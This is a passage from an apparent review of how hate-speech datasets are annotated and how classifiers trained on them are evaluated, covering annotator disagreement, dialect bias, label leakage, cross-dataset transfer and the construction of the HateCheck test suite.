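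Ross and colleagues found even lower agreement when they labelled 541 German tweets about the refugee crisis themselves. Two researchers labelled each tweet, and alpha was only 0.38 although the researchers all knew the published definitions. The team then asked 56 people questions about 20 tweets each, and 25 of these people saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the groups and questions, and in this small sample the definition did not consistently raise it. People who saw the definition did want to ban more of the tweets, 32.6% against 17.6% for the others.

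### One definition or many opinions

Low agreement between annotators is a fault only if they were supposed to agree. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of guideline. Under prescriptive guidelines, annotators apply one definition whatever they think of it, so a disagreement points to an annotator's mistake or a gap in the guidelines. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators give their own views, so a disagreement may be a real difference of opinion.

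To show the contrast, the team randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 tweets from Davidson's dataset.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

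The annotators given a short definition agreed with each other no more than those giving their personal views. The posts that caused disagreement did not differ systematically between the two groups either, so people with little guidance probably fall back on their own opinions. Detailed guidelines make labels more consistent, but the experiment doesn't show whether the guidelines define hate speech well, because 20 people can apply a bad rule consistently.

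The main argument for prescriptive labels is that a platform has to apply its own rules to everyone, so it needs training data that follow those rules. Outsiders can also read and challenge a written rule. However, no guideline covers every post, annotators need time to learn a long one, and whoever writes the guidelines may overlook the views of the people the abuse targets. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) suggests that annotators record which guideline they applied to each post, so that others can see the reason for each label.

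Descriptive labels preserve information that is lost in a majority vote. If two of five annotators find a post hateful, the majority label is "not hateful", even if those two are the only annotators from the group it attacks. Researchers can use the individual answers to train a model to predict the share of votes, or how particular groups would judge a post. *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (2025) criticises kappa for treating such differences as error. However, collecting enough answers is expensive, because Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative range of views on a post takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators. It is also hard to tell an unusual opinion from a careless answer.

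Keeping every annotator's answer makes sense under either kind of guideline, since a team can still compute a majority later and has no way to recover votes it has thrown away. Researchers can also use the individual votes to check their results, as Hakimi and colleagues did when they retested their classifiers against probabilities estimated from those votes. Their main comparison between human and machine labels came out the same way.

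Röttger and colleagues think most existing datasets fall between the two approaches, with labels that neither follow one rule consistently nor record a range of opinions that anyone could interpret.

### African American English

When guidelines leave room for judgement, labels can depend on what annotators know about the way a post is written. The best-known evidence concerns African American English (AAE), a dialect that many Black Americans and some other people use. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied it in three steps.

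A model trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and census data estimated how likely each tweet in Davidson's and Founta's datasets was to be in African American English (AAE). This probability correlated with the "offensive" label in Davidson's dataset (0.42) and the "abusive" label in Founta's (0.35). Its correlation with Davidson's "hate speech" label was slightly negative (−0.06), so the problem in that dataset lies in what annotators consider offensive.

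Next, the team trained a classifier on each dataset and measured how often it gave a label to held-out tweets that annotators had not given that label.

| Training data and label | AAE tweets | White-aligned English tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta, "hateful" | 1.7% | 0.8% |

Even so, the classifier's overall accuracy on Davidson's dataset was higher for AAE tweets (94.3%) than for white-aligned ones (87.5%).

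The difference also appeared in tweets from outside the two datasets. For tweets by people who had reported their own race, the classifier trained on Davidson's dataset gave an average "offensive" probability of 20.0% when the author was Black and 13.5% when the author was white. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same tendency in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. Such comparisons assume that neither group's tweets are more offensive on average, which is hard to verify.

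Finally, Sap and colleagues tested whether telling annotators about the dialect would help. They gathered five judgements for each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The last group was asked to think about the author's likely race. Among judgements of AAE tweets, the share saying the tweet could offend someone was 42.5% when workers saw only the tweet, 33.1% when they also saw the dialect and 30.1% when they were asked to consider race. The share saying the tweet offended the worker personally fell from 26.9% to 18.0% when workers considered race, but the drop with dialect was not statistically significant.

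The experiment shows that context changes the labels, but not that the lower figures are correct. About 75% of the workers were white, and some workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

### Annotators' beliefs

The evidence is mixed on whether recruiting more Black annotators would help. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, ran two studies in the United States. In one, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts. Each of those posts received six ratings, two each from white conservatives, white liberals and Black annotators. Participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs.

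Annotators' ratings of anti-Black posts were strongly related to their beliefs. In the study with 641 people, those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), and those who thought hate speech was harmful rated them as more offensive (0.45). Conservatives also gave lower ratings than liberals. The difference by race was small in comparison, with Black annotators giving an average rating of 3.85 out of 5 and white annotators 3.59.

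Neither study found a detectable difference between Black and white annotators in how offensive they found posts in AAE, although Röttger and colleagues cite this research for a difference between Black and non-Black annotators. Conservative annotators rated AAE posts as somewhat more racist in both studies, but in the 15-post study the association was tiny and not quite significant. Annotators with traditional values tended to find swear words more offensive.

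These are correlations, and they come from questions that invited personal opinions. Detailed guidelines would probably weaken them. Expertise alone may not weaken them, since experts and crowd workers show similar biases when labelling hate speech, according to a finding cited by Rahman and colleagues.

### Adjusting for strict and lenient annotators

A team can estimate how each annotator uses the rating scale and correct for it, instead of outvoting the unusual ones. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) did this in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which has 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Its 11,143 annotators, all in the United States, answered ten questions per comment on topics such as insult, dehumanisation and violence. The answers place a comment on a continuous scale from support for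 a group, through neutral remarks, to calls for genocide.

The method is a Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. For two neighbouring answers to a question, k − 1 and k, with k the more hateful, it assumes

log (p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how extreme a comment must be before people endorse the question, and τ_k is how hard it is to move up to answer k. α is the annotator's "severity", and an annotator with a high α is less likely to call a given comment hateful. This α is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha.

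Suppose θ − δ − τ_k is 1 for some comment and question. For an annotator with α = −1, the right-hand side is 2, so this person picks the more hateful of the two answers with probability e²/(1 + e²), or 88%. For an annotator with α = 1, the right-hand side is 0 and the probability is 50%. These two annotators can disagree often even though their answers are consistent with the same value of θ.

Annotators must label some of the same comments for their severity to be estimated, so each person labelled six comments from a shared reference set and 20 others. The scores had a reliability of 94%, enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness. The method mainly improves the labels, since a language model trained to predict the ten answers had a correlation of 0.843 with the final score, hardly better than the 0.839 of a similar model trained on the score directly.

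Estimating each annotator's severity corrects for those who are consistently stricter or more lenient than the others, but not for a bias that all annotators share, because a shared bias raises the comment's θ instead. Kennedy and colleagues warn that annotators can agree on a biased assessment.

### Labels from language models

A team can now give its guidelines to a large language model and have it label every post. Hakimi and colleagues paid $28 for GPT-5.2's labels on all 25,974 comments in their pool, or about a tenth of a cent each. Human labels cost about 8.3 cents each.

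They then trained four German or multilingual classifiers on human or machine labels and tested them against the majority vote of human annotators. ModernGBERT's macro F1 was 0.726 after training on 3,800 human labels, 0.760 with GPT-5.2's labels for the same comments, and 0.771 with 24,774 machine labels. One of the other three classifiers scored higher with the human labels (0.740) than with the larger machine-labelled set (0.718). Each human training label came from a single annotator, which may have put the human labels at a disadvantage in a test against majority votes.

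The wording of the task affected GPT-5.2's labels, as it had affected people's. GPT-5.2 labelled 30.2% of the pool as anti-immigrant when asked one overall question and 21.8% when asked the two separate questions. Some errors remained under either wording. GPT-5.2 labelled comments about border control, a small topic, as anti-immigrant at least 45 percentage points more often than people did. Classifiers trained on machine labels were more confident when wrong than those trained on human labels, so a platform that sends only uncertain cases to human moderators would catch fewer of these classifiers' mistakes.

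Other comparisons confirm that language models label posts differently from human annotators. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer the questions used for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. All nine were more likely than the median human annotator to identify signs of hate, although they were generally less likely than expected to do so on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Reversing the order of the questions made most models less likely to identify hate, significantly so for four. Compared with what their overall tendency to identify hate predicted, all nine were more likely to find it in comments about Muslims, and most were less likely to find it in comments about gay people.

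The models' answers to the violence question agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76), but the models did not use the five answer options in a sensible order. High agreement between models therefore does not guarantee that the scale works.

Automatic labelling can flag too many posts or too few. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), which replicates a test of hate-speech detectors, reports that automatic labels matched human ones 86.4% of the time and more often marked non-hate as hate than the reverse. But *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites evidence that two older models, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, label too few posts as abusive.

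Language models share the bias against AAE. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 short messages, each in both standard American English and AAE, and had 19 models judge them. Eighteen models rated the AAE versions as toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. The messages are few and artificial, but both versions of each have the same content, so content can't explain the gap. Törnberg argues that the usual safeguard, comparing a model's labels with human ones on a small sample, is unlikely to reveal such a bias.

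Telling annotators about a tweet's dialect helped when the annotators were people, but not when they were language models. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that models given this information assigned AAE tweets to negative classes more often. Asking a model to answer as a person of a certain background also can't replace recruiting such people. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, found that the biases of models in these roles differ significantly from those of human annotators.

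### How label errors add up

Even a low error rate can spoil the labels when hate is rare. Suppose three annotators judge each post independently, and each is right 85% of the time. The majority is right if all three are, or exactly two:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.939

A majority that is right 93.9% of the time sounds good. But suppose that only 500 of 10,000 posts (5%) are hateful.

| | Hateful | Not hateful |
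|---|---|---|
| Majority label "hateful" | 470 | 577 |
| Majority label "not hateful" | 30 | 8,923 |

Of the 1,047 posts labelled hateful, 577 (about 55%) are not hateful. On a test set with these labels, a classifier that classified every post correctly would have an F1 of only 0.61.

The 55% depends heavily on the example's assumptions and is not an estimate for any real dataset. If 36.7% of the posts were hateful, the average share of abuse in Vidgen and Derczynski's review, 10% of the posts the same annotators labelled hateful would be harmless. Real annotators also make more errors on difficult posts and rarely mistake plainly harmless ones for hate speech. In Hakimi and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators agreed on 56% to 69% of comments on contested topics and over 90% on clear-cut ones. If each annotator in the example misjudged only 2% of the harmless posts, the majority would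 wrongly label about 11 of them as hateful instead of 577.

Annotators with similar backgrounds and the same guidelines tend to misread the same posts, and voting cannot correct a mistake that everyone makes. If all three annotators were wrong about the same 15% of posts, the majority would be right only 85% of the time, and 77% of the posts labelled hateful would be harmless. The calculation assumes that every post has a correct label, which is doubtful for the posts people disagree about most.

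Random labelling errors tend to lower every classifier's score, because they follow no pattern in the text that a classifier could use to predict them. A classifier can learn to reproduce errors that annotators share, because these do follow a pattern. Suppose a test set has 500 hateful posts and 400 harmless posts in African American English (AAE) that annotators wrongly labelled hateful. A classifier that flags only the 500 hateful posts has a recall of 56% and an F1 of 0.71, while one that also flags the 400 harmless posts has an F1 of 1.

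The same effect may be present in Sap and colleagues' 2019 results. Their false-positive rate of 46.3% covers only AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive. If the annotators and the classifier both labelled a harmless AAE tweet offensive, the classifier's label counted as correct.

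## Why scores on held-out data run high

Some published scores for hate-speech classifiers are too high because researchers let copies of test posts, or information about their labels, into the training data. But even without such mistakes, a classifier can score well on the test posts and do badly on other text, because the test posts share the quirks of the training posts.

### What a held-out score estimates

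Let P be the distribution behind a dataset. Drawing from P means finding a post by the team's search method and labelling it by the team's guidelines. Write f for the classifier, x for a post and y for its label. The loss ℓ(f(x), y) is 1 if the classifier gets the label wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The expected error under P is

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

The average loss on a held-out split is an unbiased estimate of R_P(f), provided that the test posts come from P and did not influence f. A larger test set makes the estimate more precise. The test split of Davidson's dataset has 144 hateful tweets, so a measured recall of 70% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Four times as many hateful tweets would halve that error.

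A platform needs a classifier to work on a different distribution, Q, such as next month's posts judged by its own rules. The error rate on the dataset's distribution, P, puts no limit on the error rate on Q. If a classifier gets 5% of posts wrong under P, it gets 100% wrong under a distribution made up of only those posts. No real platform has such an extreme mix of posts, but relying on a held-out score means assuming that Q resembles P, and splitting the dataset cannot test that assumption.

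Scores on held-out data run high mainly because classifiers learn shortcuts, which are surface cues that predict the label in one dataset but do not define hate. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 posts containing "football", and 950 are abusive because of how the dataset's creators searched for posts. A random 80/20 split puts about 200 of these posts in the test set, about 190 of them abusive. A classifier that flags every post containing "football" then has a precision of about 95% on them. If only 5% of football posts on the platform are abusive, the same rule has a precision of 5% there.

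Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on Waseem and Hovy's dataset, which contains many sexist tweets about football commentators, and applied it to 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier labelled 70% of them abusive. The team checked the tweets by hand and found that at most 5% were abusive, so the classifier's precision was no higher than about 7%.

Q can differ from P in two ways, because

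P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

The first factor describes which posts appear, and the second describes which label people give a particular post. In the football example, only the first factor changes, because the mix of tweets that mention football is different but annotators would label any given tweet as before. If another team defines hate differently, the second factor changes, and even a classifier that has learned the first team's definition perfectly will score lower on the other team's data.

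### Leaks between training and test

Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, reran two systems with published F1 scores of 93 and 94 out of 100 on Waseem and Hovy's dataset. They reproduced both scores but also found a flaw in each system's testing procedure, which they identified only by reading the code.

The first system, by Badjatiya and colleagues, worked in two stages. A neural network learned a vector for each word from the labelled tweets, and a set of decision trees then classified each tweet by the average of its word vectors. The team held out test tweets only in the second stage, so the word vectors already contained information about the test labels. When Arango and colleagues learned the vectors from the training tweets alone, macro F1 fell from 93.1 to 73.1, and recall on sexist tweets fell from 87.5% to 47.8%.

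Agrawal and Awekar, who built the second system, had copied the hateful tweets several times to give them more weight. This is common practice, but they did it before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet could end up on both sides. Suppose every hateful tweet appears three times and 15% of the data goes into the test set. For a hateful tweet in the test set, the chance that at least one of its two other copies is in the training set is

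1 − 0.15² ≈ 0.98

Copying hateful tweets before splitting a dataset puts copies of the same tweet in both the training and test sets. A program that labeled a test tweet hateful whenever it also appeared in the training set would then catch about 98% of the hateful tweets, with no false positives if the data had no other duplicates. Arango and colleagues put the recall of such a program at 38%, which understates the problem because 38% is the chance that a given tweet lands on both sides of the split. When they copied tweets only after splitting, macro F1 fell from 94.5 to 79.6.

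A random split can put tweets by the same author in both the training and test data. This is a fair test if the aim is to catch new tweets by the same few accounts, but not if the aim is to catch hate from strangers. Arango and colleagues calculate that recognising the most prolific racist account and the most prolific sexist one would be enough for an F1 of 87. They then split the data so that no author appeared in both sets.

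| Macro F1 | Badjatiya and colleagues | Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Leak removed | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| No shared authors | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| Tested on another Twitter dataset | 47.5 | 47.2 |

The first two rows come from a task with three classes (racist, sexist and neither) and the last two from a task with two, so the drop between them doesn't isolate the effect of author overlap. The share of hateful tweets also differed, at about 53% in the author-separated test sets (as implied by the published precision and recall) and 32% in the whole dataset. But a change in proportions alone does not lower recall, and the two systems caught only 15.4% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets by new authors.

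The other Twitter dataset in the table is from SemEval 2019, a research competition, and covers hate against immigrants and women. To try to improve the scores on it, Arango and colleagues capped each author in the training data at 250 tweets per class and added the hateful tweets from Davidson's dataset. F1 on the hateful class rose from about 21 to 52.8 for one system and 62.3 for the other, with half as much training data.

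Flagging every tweet would already give an F1 of 59, because 42% of the SemEval tweets are hateful, so that improvement is smaller than it sounds. The second system wrongly flagged about two thirds of the harmless tweets, and macro F1 rose only to 51.6 and 54.1. The new training set may also have introduced its own shortcut. Nearly half of its hateful tweets came from Davidson's dataset and none of its harmless ones did, so any difference in style between the two datasets helps predict the label.

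### Honest scores on a narrow distribution

With these mistakes corrected, scores on Waseem and Hovy's dataset are still in the 70s. Wiegand and colleagues deleted words from the tweets to estimate how much of such a score depends on shortcuts. Their classifier had a macro F1 of 80.5 in cross-validation. They picked 25 words, such as "announcer" and "sport", that have nothing to do with abuse but were among the 100 most strongly associated with it in the dataset. Removing these words from all tweets lowered F1 to 74.7. Removing only the 17 search terms that Waseem and Hovy had used to find tweets lowered it from 80.5 to 76.3.

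The 25 words make up only about 0.2% of the vocabulary. The full effect of topic bias is probably larger, because the team checked only the top 100 words and a classifier can pick up the same topics from the remaining words.

Shortcuts are especially misleading for implicit hate, which has no abusive words for a classifier to learn from. Across the six datasets that Wiegand and colleagues compared, scores mostly rise with the share of abuse that is explicit, from 70.4 on the Facebook dataset, which has the lowest share, to 88.2 on the Wikipedia comments, which have the highest. The exception is Waseem and Hovy's dataset, where the score is almost nine points higher than on Warner and Hirschberg's even though less of the abuse is explicit. Wiegand and colleagues attribute this to bias in the dataset, which means a classifier can label a subtly sexist tweet correctly just because it mentions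 football.

Newer models still have this difficulty. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) cites evidence that the internal representations of BERT-like models separate explicit hate well but group implicit hate with harmless text. It says that models still do not transfer fully between the two styles.

Wiegand and colleagues blame the way teams sample posts, but their six datasets also come from different sites. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, tried to separate the two explanations by sampling the same source in two ways. They drew sets of 20,000 posts from the Wikipedia comments and, separately, from Civil Comments. They chose some sets at random and limited others to posts containing topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism". They then trained and tested a classifier within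 each set.

| F1 on the abusive class | Random sample | Topic sample |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 65.6 | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments | 33.7 | 28.9 |

Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text matters more than the sampling method. The table supports this, since the gap between sources is 32 points for random samples and 23 for topic samples. But it does not support their statement that sampling makes a difference of only about 1%, which matches little besides the accuracy gap on Civil Comments. In macro F1, the measure Wiegand and colleagues used, the difference from sampling is 6.6 points on Wikipedia and 2.7 on Civil Comments.

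The experiment also does not address the main worry about topic sampling. Razo and Kübler tested each classifier on the same kind of sample it was trained on, so a shortcut that works only in topic samples would have raised the score on those samples. They leave training on one kind of sample and testing on the other for future work.

Their check of the word list used to measure explicit abuse is more damaging. In a random sample of Wikipedia comments, Wiegand and colleagues' lexicon matched 91% of the abusive ones but also 77% of the harmless ones. Three native speakers reviewed a smaller version and rejected many of its words, including "aloof" and "gossip". Using the 151 words they kept, 64% of the abuse on Wikipedia and 32% of the abuse in Civil Comments is explicit, so Wikipedia, the easier source, is still the more explicit one. However, Wikipedia's random and topic samples have nearly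 the same share of explicit abuse, so explicitness cannot explain the 14-point gap between them.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

The simplest way to look for shortcuts is to test a classifier on a dataset it was not trained on, since a quirk of one dataset is unlikely to recur in another. Wiegand and colleagues did this with all six datasets, after reducing the labels in each to "abusive" and "not abusive". These are their macro F1 scores for four of the datasets.

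| Trained on | Wikipedia | Founta | Waseem and Hovy | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 88.2 | 85.8 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| Founta | 84.7 | 87.3 | 64.8 | 61.3 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 61.2 | 60.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |
| Facebook | 69.3 | 65.9 | 59.2 | 70.4 |

Classifiers trained on either Wikipedia editors' comments or Founta's tweets do almost as well on the other dataset as on their own, even though the kinds of text differ. Both datasets are close to random samples and are full of swear words. The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scores about 20 points lower on either of them than on its own dataset. Its score of 61 on Wikipedia is not far above the 47 it would get by flagging nothing.

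Comparing one classifier's scores across test sets, along a row, mixes up the difficulty of the test sets with the quality of the classifier. Comparing different classifiers on the same test set, down a column, avoids this problem. The Facebook classifier scores 69.3 on Wikipedia, only a point below its score on its own data, but a classifier trained on Wikipedia scores 88.2 on the same comments. Wikipedia is an easier test, so the one-point drop doesn't show that the Facebook classifier transfers well.

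An overall score can also hide which kinds of hate a classifier misses. For *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) trained BERT on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, then tested it on tweets from two datasets, one by Founta et al. and the other by Waseem and Hovy.

| Test tweets | Number | Correctly classified |
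|---|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta) | 27,150 | 94% |
| Hateful (Founta) | 4,965 | 62% |
| Racist (Waseem and Hovy) | 1,976 | 35% |
| Sexist (Waseem and Hovy) | 3,430 | 26% |
| Normal (Founta) | 53,851 | 96% |

The classifier's overall macro F1 on the tweets is 90, as good as its score on Wikipedia. It is that high because merely abusive tweets outnumber the hateful, racist and sexist ones by almost three to one. The classifier caught about 45% of those three groups combined.

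Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko then looked for shortcuts in the harmless comments in the training data. They sorted all the comments into 20 topics using a topic model, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. Eleven of the topics were about editing Wikipedia, such as links, deletions and page layout. These eleven topics contained 54% of all comments but only 18% of the toxic ones. A classifier trained on such data can learn that talk about editing is harmless, which doesn't help it judge tweets.

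Removing the harmless comments on these topics raised the share of tweets classified correctly by 5 points for hateful and racist tweets, 4 for sexist ones and 1 for normal ones. F1 on the Wikipedia test set stayed at 89, so the held-out scores gave no reason to prefer the classifier that did better on tweets. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 30,000 comments, with the proportions unchanged, made no difference to the results on the tweets.

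Large language models transfer better, though not reliably. In 2026, *xList-Hate* tested fine-tuned models on datasets they had not trained on. It measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Training dataset | BERT, same dataset | BERT, other datasets | Gemma 3 27B, same dataset | Gemma 3 27B, other datasets |
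|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.869 | 0.742 | 0.913 | 0.889 |
| HateXplain | 0.866 | 0.688 | 0.915 | 0.864 |
| Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum | 0.845 | 0.665 | 0.950 | 0.862 |

BERT's score drops by 0.13 to 0.18 on average, while the score of Gemma, an open-weight Google model with about 250 times as many parameters, drops by 0.02 to 0.09. But a larger model doesn't always have a smaller drop. Mistral 24B, which is almost as large as Gemma, fell from 0.924 to 0.658 after training on HateXplain. The large models' pretraining text may also have included some of these public datasets, which would be another kind of leak.

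AUC does not depend on a threshold, so it leaves out errors caused by a threshold that suits one dataset but not another. F1 includes these errors, and it also differs widely between datasets. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four existing detectors on four benchmarks. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, had an F1 of 85.3 on a benchmark of machine-generated text and 55.5 on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Cardiff-RoBERTa had an F1 of 90.8 on Davidson's tweets and 68.8 on the same corpus. The corpus's labels may account for part of these differences, because its hatefulness scores are continuous and researchers have to choose the score at which a text counts as hateful.

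### Merging datasets

If each dataset has its own shortcuts, training on many datasets at once should make each shortcut less useful. In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) combined the English tweets from 13 datasets (83,230 in total) and reduced their labels to "hate" and "not hate". They compared models trained on all the datasets with models trained on one, using macro F1 averaged over 12 test sets.

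Merging the datasets helped every model. TimeLMs, a BERT-like model pretrained partly on tweets, scored 70.7 with the merged data and 61.0 with the best single dataset. To find out whether variety or quantity was responsible, the researchers also cut the merged data to the size of the best single dataset, about 1,150 tweets. TimeLMs then scored 64.0, so variety appears to account for about a third of its gain. In the same comparison with about 5,290 tweets, BERTweet, another model for tweets, kept most of its gain (58.3 with one dataset, 68.6 with the small merged set and 70.1 with all the data). The small merged sets also had equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets, which may have helped as much as their variety.

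Much of the improvement is not evidence of better transfer, because the merged training data included the training part of every dataset in the average. All 12 tests were therefore in-distribution for the merged models, while only one was for each single-dataset model. The clearest case is a dataset on prejudice against East Asians during the COVID-19 pandemic. The single-dataset TimeLMs model scored 9.8 on it, and the merged model, which had trained on about 3,000 of its tweets, scored 68.0. A fairer experiment would train on all datasets but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset.

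Antypas and Camacho-Collados built one test set from outside the collection, with 171 new tweets. Training on the full merged data improved the four language models' scores on these tweets by 0 to 4 points over the best single dataset, while training on the small balanced sets improved them by 10 to 25 points. Only 20 of the tweets are hateful, so one hateful tweet changes recall by 5 points, and the results only weakly suggest that balance matters more than size.

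Merging datasets usually means merging their labels too. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) combines 16 datasets and counts offensive posts as hate, which roughly doubles the share of HateXplain posts labeled hateful, to 59%. The paper warns readers to consider this when comparing datasets.

Adding a second dataset to the training data can also lower a classifier's score on the original one. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a multilingual version of BERT jointly on the OLID tweets and on MLMA, a hate-speech dataset in English, French and Arabic. Depending on the training method, performance rose by 8.1 to 42.6 points on MLMA and fell by 3.2 to 4.1 points on OLID.

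### Different definitions or failed learning

A classifier that makes no mistakes under the definition of hate speech it was trained on can still lose points on a dataset that uses a different definition. Suppose a classifier applies one team's guidelines perfectly. A second team labels 500 posts hateful, but only 300 of them are hateful under the first team's guidelines. The classifier flags those 300 and nothing else, so its recall on the second team's dataset is 60% and its F1 is 75%.

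Differing definitions of abuse probably explain part of the result in Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's test. The Wikipedia annotators looked for comments likely to drive people out of a discussion, while Waseem and Hovy counted any tweet that misrepresents a minority or criticises it without justification. A calmly worded stereotype about women can be sexist by the second standard and not toxic by the first, so a classifier that misses such a tweet may be following its training labels correctly. The Wikipedia data also had few examples of sexist or racist abuse. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko name both causes but don't measure how much each contributes. Removing the editing topics recovered only 4 of the 74 points by which the classifier fell short on sexist tweets, so that topic bias was a minor cause.

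One way to make progress is to keep the definition fixed and change only the topic. Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz, in *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, collected 100,000 English and 100,000 Turkish tweets, divided equally among religion, gender, race, politics and sports. A pool of 20 students labelled them all under one set of guidelines as hateful, offensive or normal. The researchers trained a model on one topic, S, tested it on another, T, and calculated

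recovery(S, T) = M(S, T) / M(T, T)

where M(S, T) is the F1 of a model trained on S and tested on T. Like the comparison down a column, this ratio allows for the difficulty of the test set. Average recovery was 96% in English and 92% in Turkish. Gender was among the hardest topics to recover from the others (91% in both languages), and models trained on sports lost the most when they moved to other topics.

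These ratios are too coarse to show whether the much larger drops between datasets come from topic or from differences in definition, platform and search method. They use an F1 averaged across classes and weighted by class size. About 66% of the English tweets are normal and only 7% are hateful, so F1 on hateful tweets could fall by 50 points and the weighted average would fall by less than 4. Toraman and colleagues also tested a model trained on HateXplain, which has different guidelines and comes partly from another platform. It reached 94% of the score of a model trained on their own data, so a change of dataset looks about as harmless on this measure as a change of topic.

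Ren and colleagues separated the loss in performance into two parts by training their model on the English tweets of OLID and testing it on each language of MLMA. They call the drop on English MLMA the dataset effect, because the language has not changed, and any further drop on French or Arabic the language effect. The dataset effect was much larger. It does not isolate the effect of differing definitions, though, because the two datasets also differ in topic and in the share of offensive posts, which is about a third in OLID and 88% in the English part of MLMA. Ren and colleagues conclude that this class balance, rather than the distance between languages, determines how well a model transfers across languages.

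Relabelling would give a more direct answer. Let Q′ be the posts of the second dataset with labels assigned under the first dataset's guidelines. The increase in error then splits into two parts:

R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = [R_Q′(f) − R_P(f)] + [R_Q(f) − R_Q′(f)]

A classifier's score can drop on a second dataset because the posts are unfamiliar or because the labels follow a different definition. Shortcuts learned from the first dataset lower the score on unfamiliar posts even when the definition is unchanged. Researchers could separate the two effects by relabelling some of the second dataset's posts under the first dataset's definition. A few hundred relabelled posts would be enough for a rough estimate, but none of these cross-dataset studies includes them. Some of the material already exists, because one of the datasets that Antypas and Camacho-Collados merged contains tweets from Waseem and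 Hovy's collection that Samory and colleagues relabelled for sexism. Annotators also disagree when they use the same definition, so researchers would need to relabel the same posts under the second dataset's own guidelines too and measure how many labels change.

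## Tests built around negation, counter speech and group names

A functional test is a set of short sentences that all check one ability, such as recognising that "No GROUP deserves to die" is not a threat. Each sentence has a label that hardly anyone disputes. The test is much narrower than a comparison across datasets, where a lower score does not show which posts the classifier got wrong or why. Software engineers test programs in a similar way, by choosing inputs and comparing the output with what the program should return. This requires no access to the code, so the method also works on commercial services whose models are secret.

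### How HateCheck was built

HateCheck is the best-known suite of such tests. To decide what to test, Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people who dealt with online hate at 16 British, German and American non-governmental organisations. They asked, among other things, what moderation systems get wrong. Several interviewees complained that the systems flag people who quote abuse to call it out, which is a form of counter speech.

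The review and the interviews produced 59 candidate abilities. The team dropped those that need more than a single English text, such as an image or an earlier message, and those where people disagree about the right answer, such as hateful jokes. Of the 29 tests that remained, 18 contain hateful sentences, including threats, slurs and hate phrased as a question. The other 11 contain contrast cases, which are harmless sentences the team wrote by changing as little of a hateful sentence as possible. "You have to stop calling GROUP disgusting" shares its key words with "GROUP are disgusting", so a classifier that relies only on those words will get one of the two wrong.

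Most of the sentences come from 460 templates with a gap for a group name or a slur. The team filled each group gap with women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants, producing seven sentences that differ only in the group named. The team wrote another 406 sentences individually, for a total of 3,901 cases averaging about nine words.

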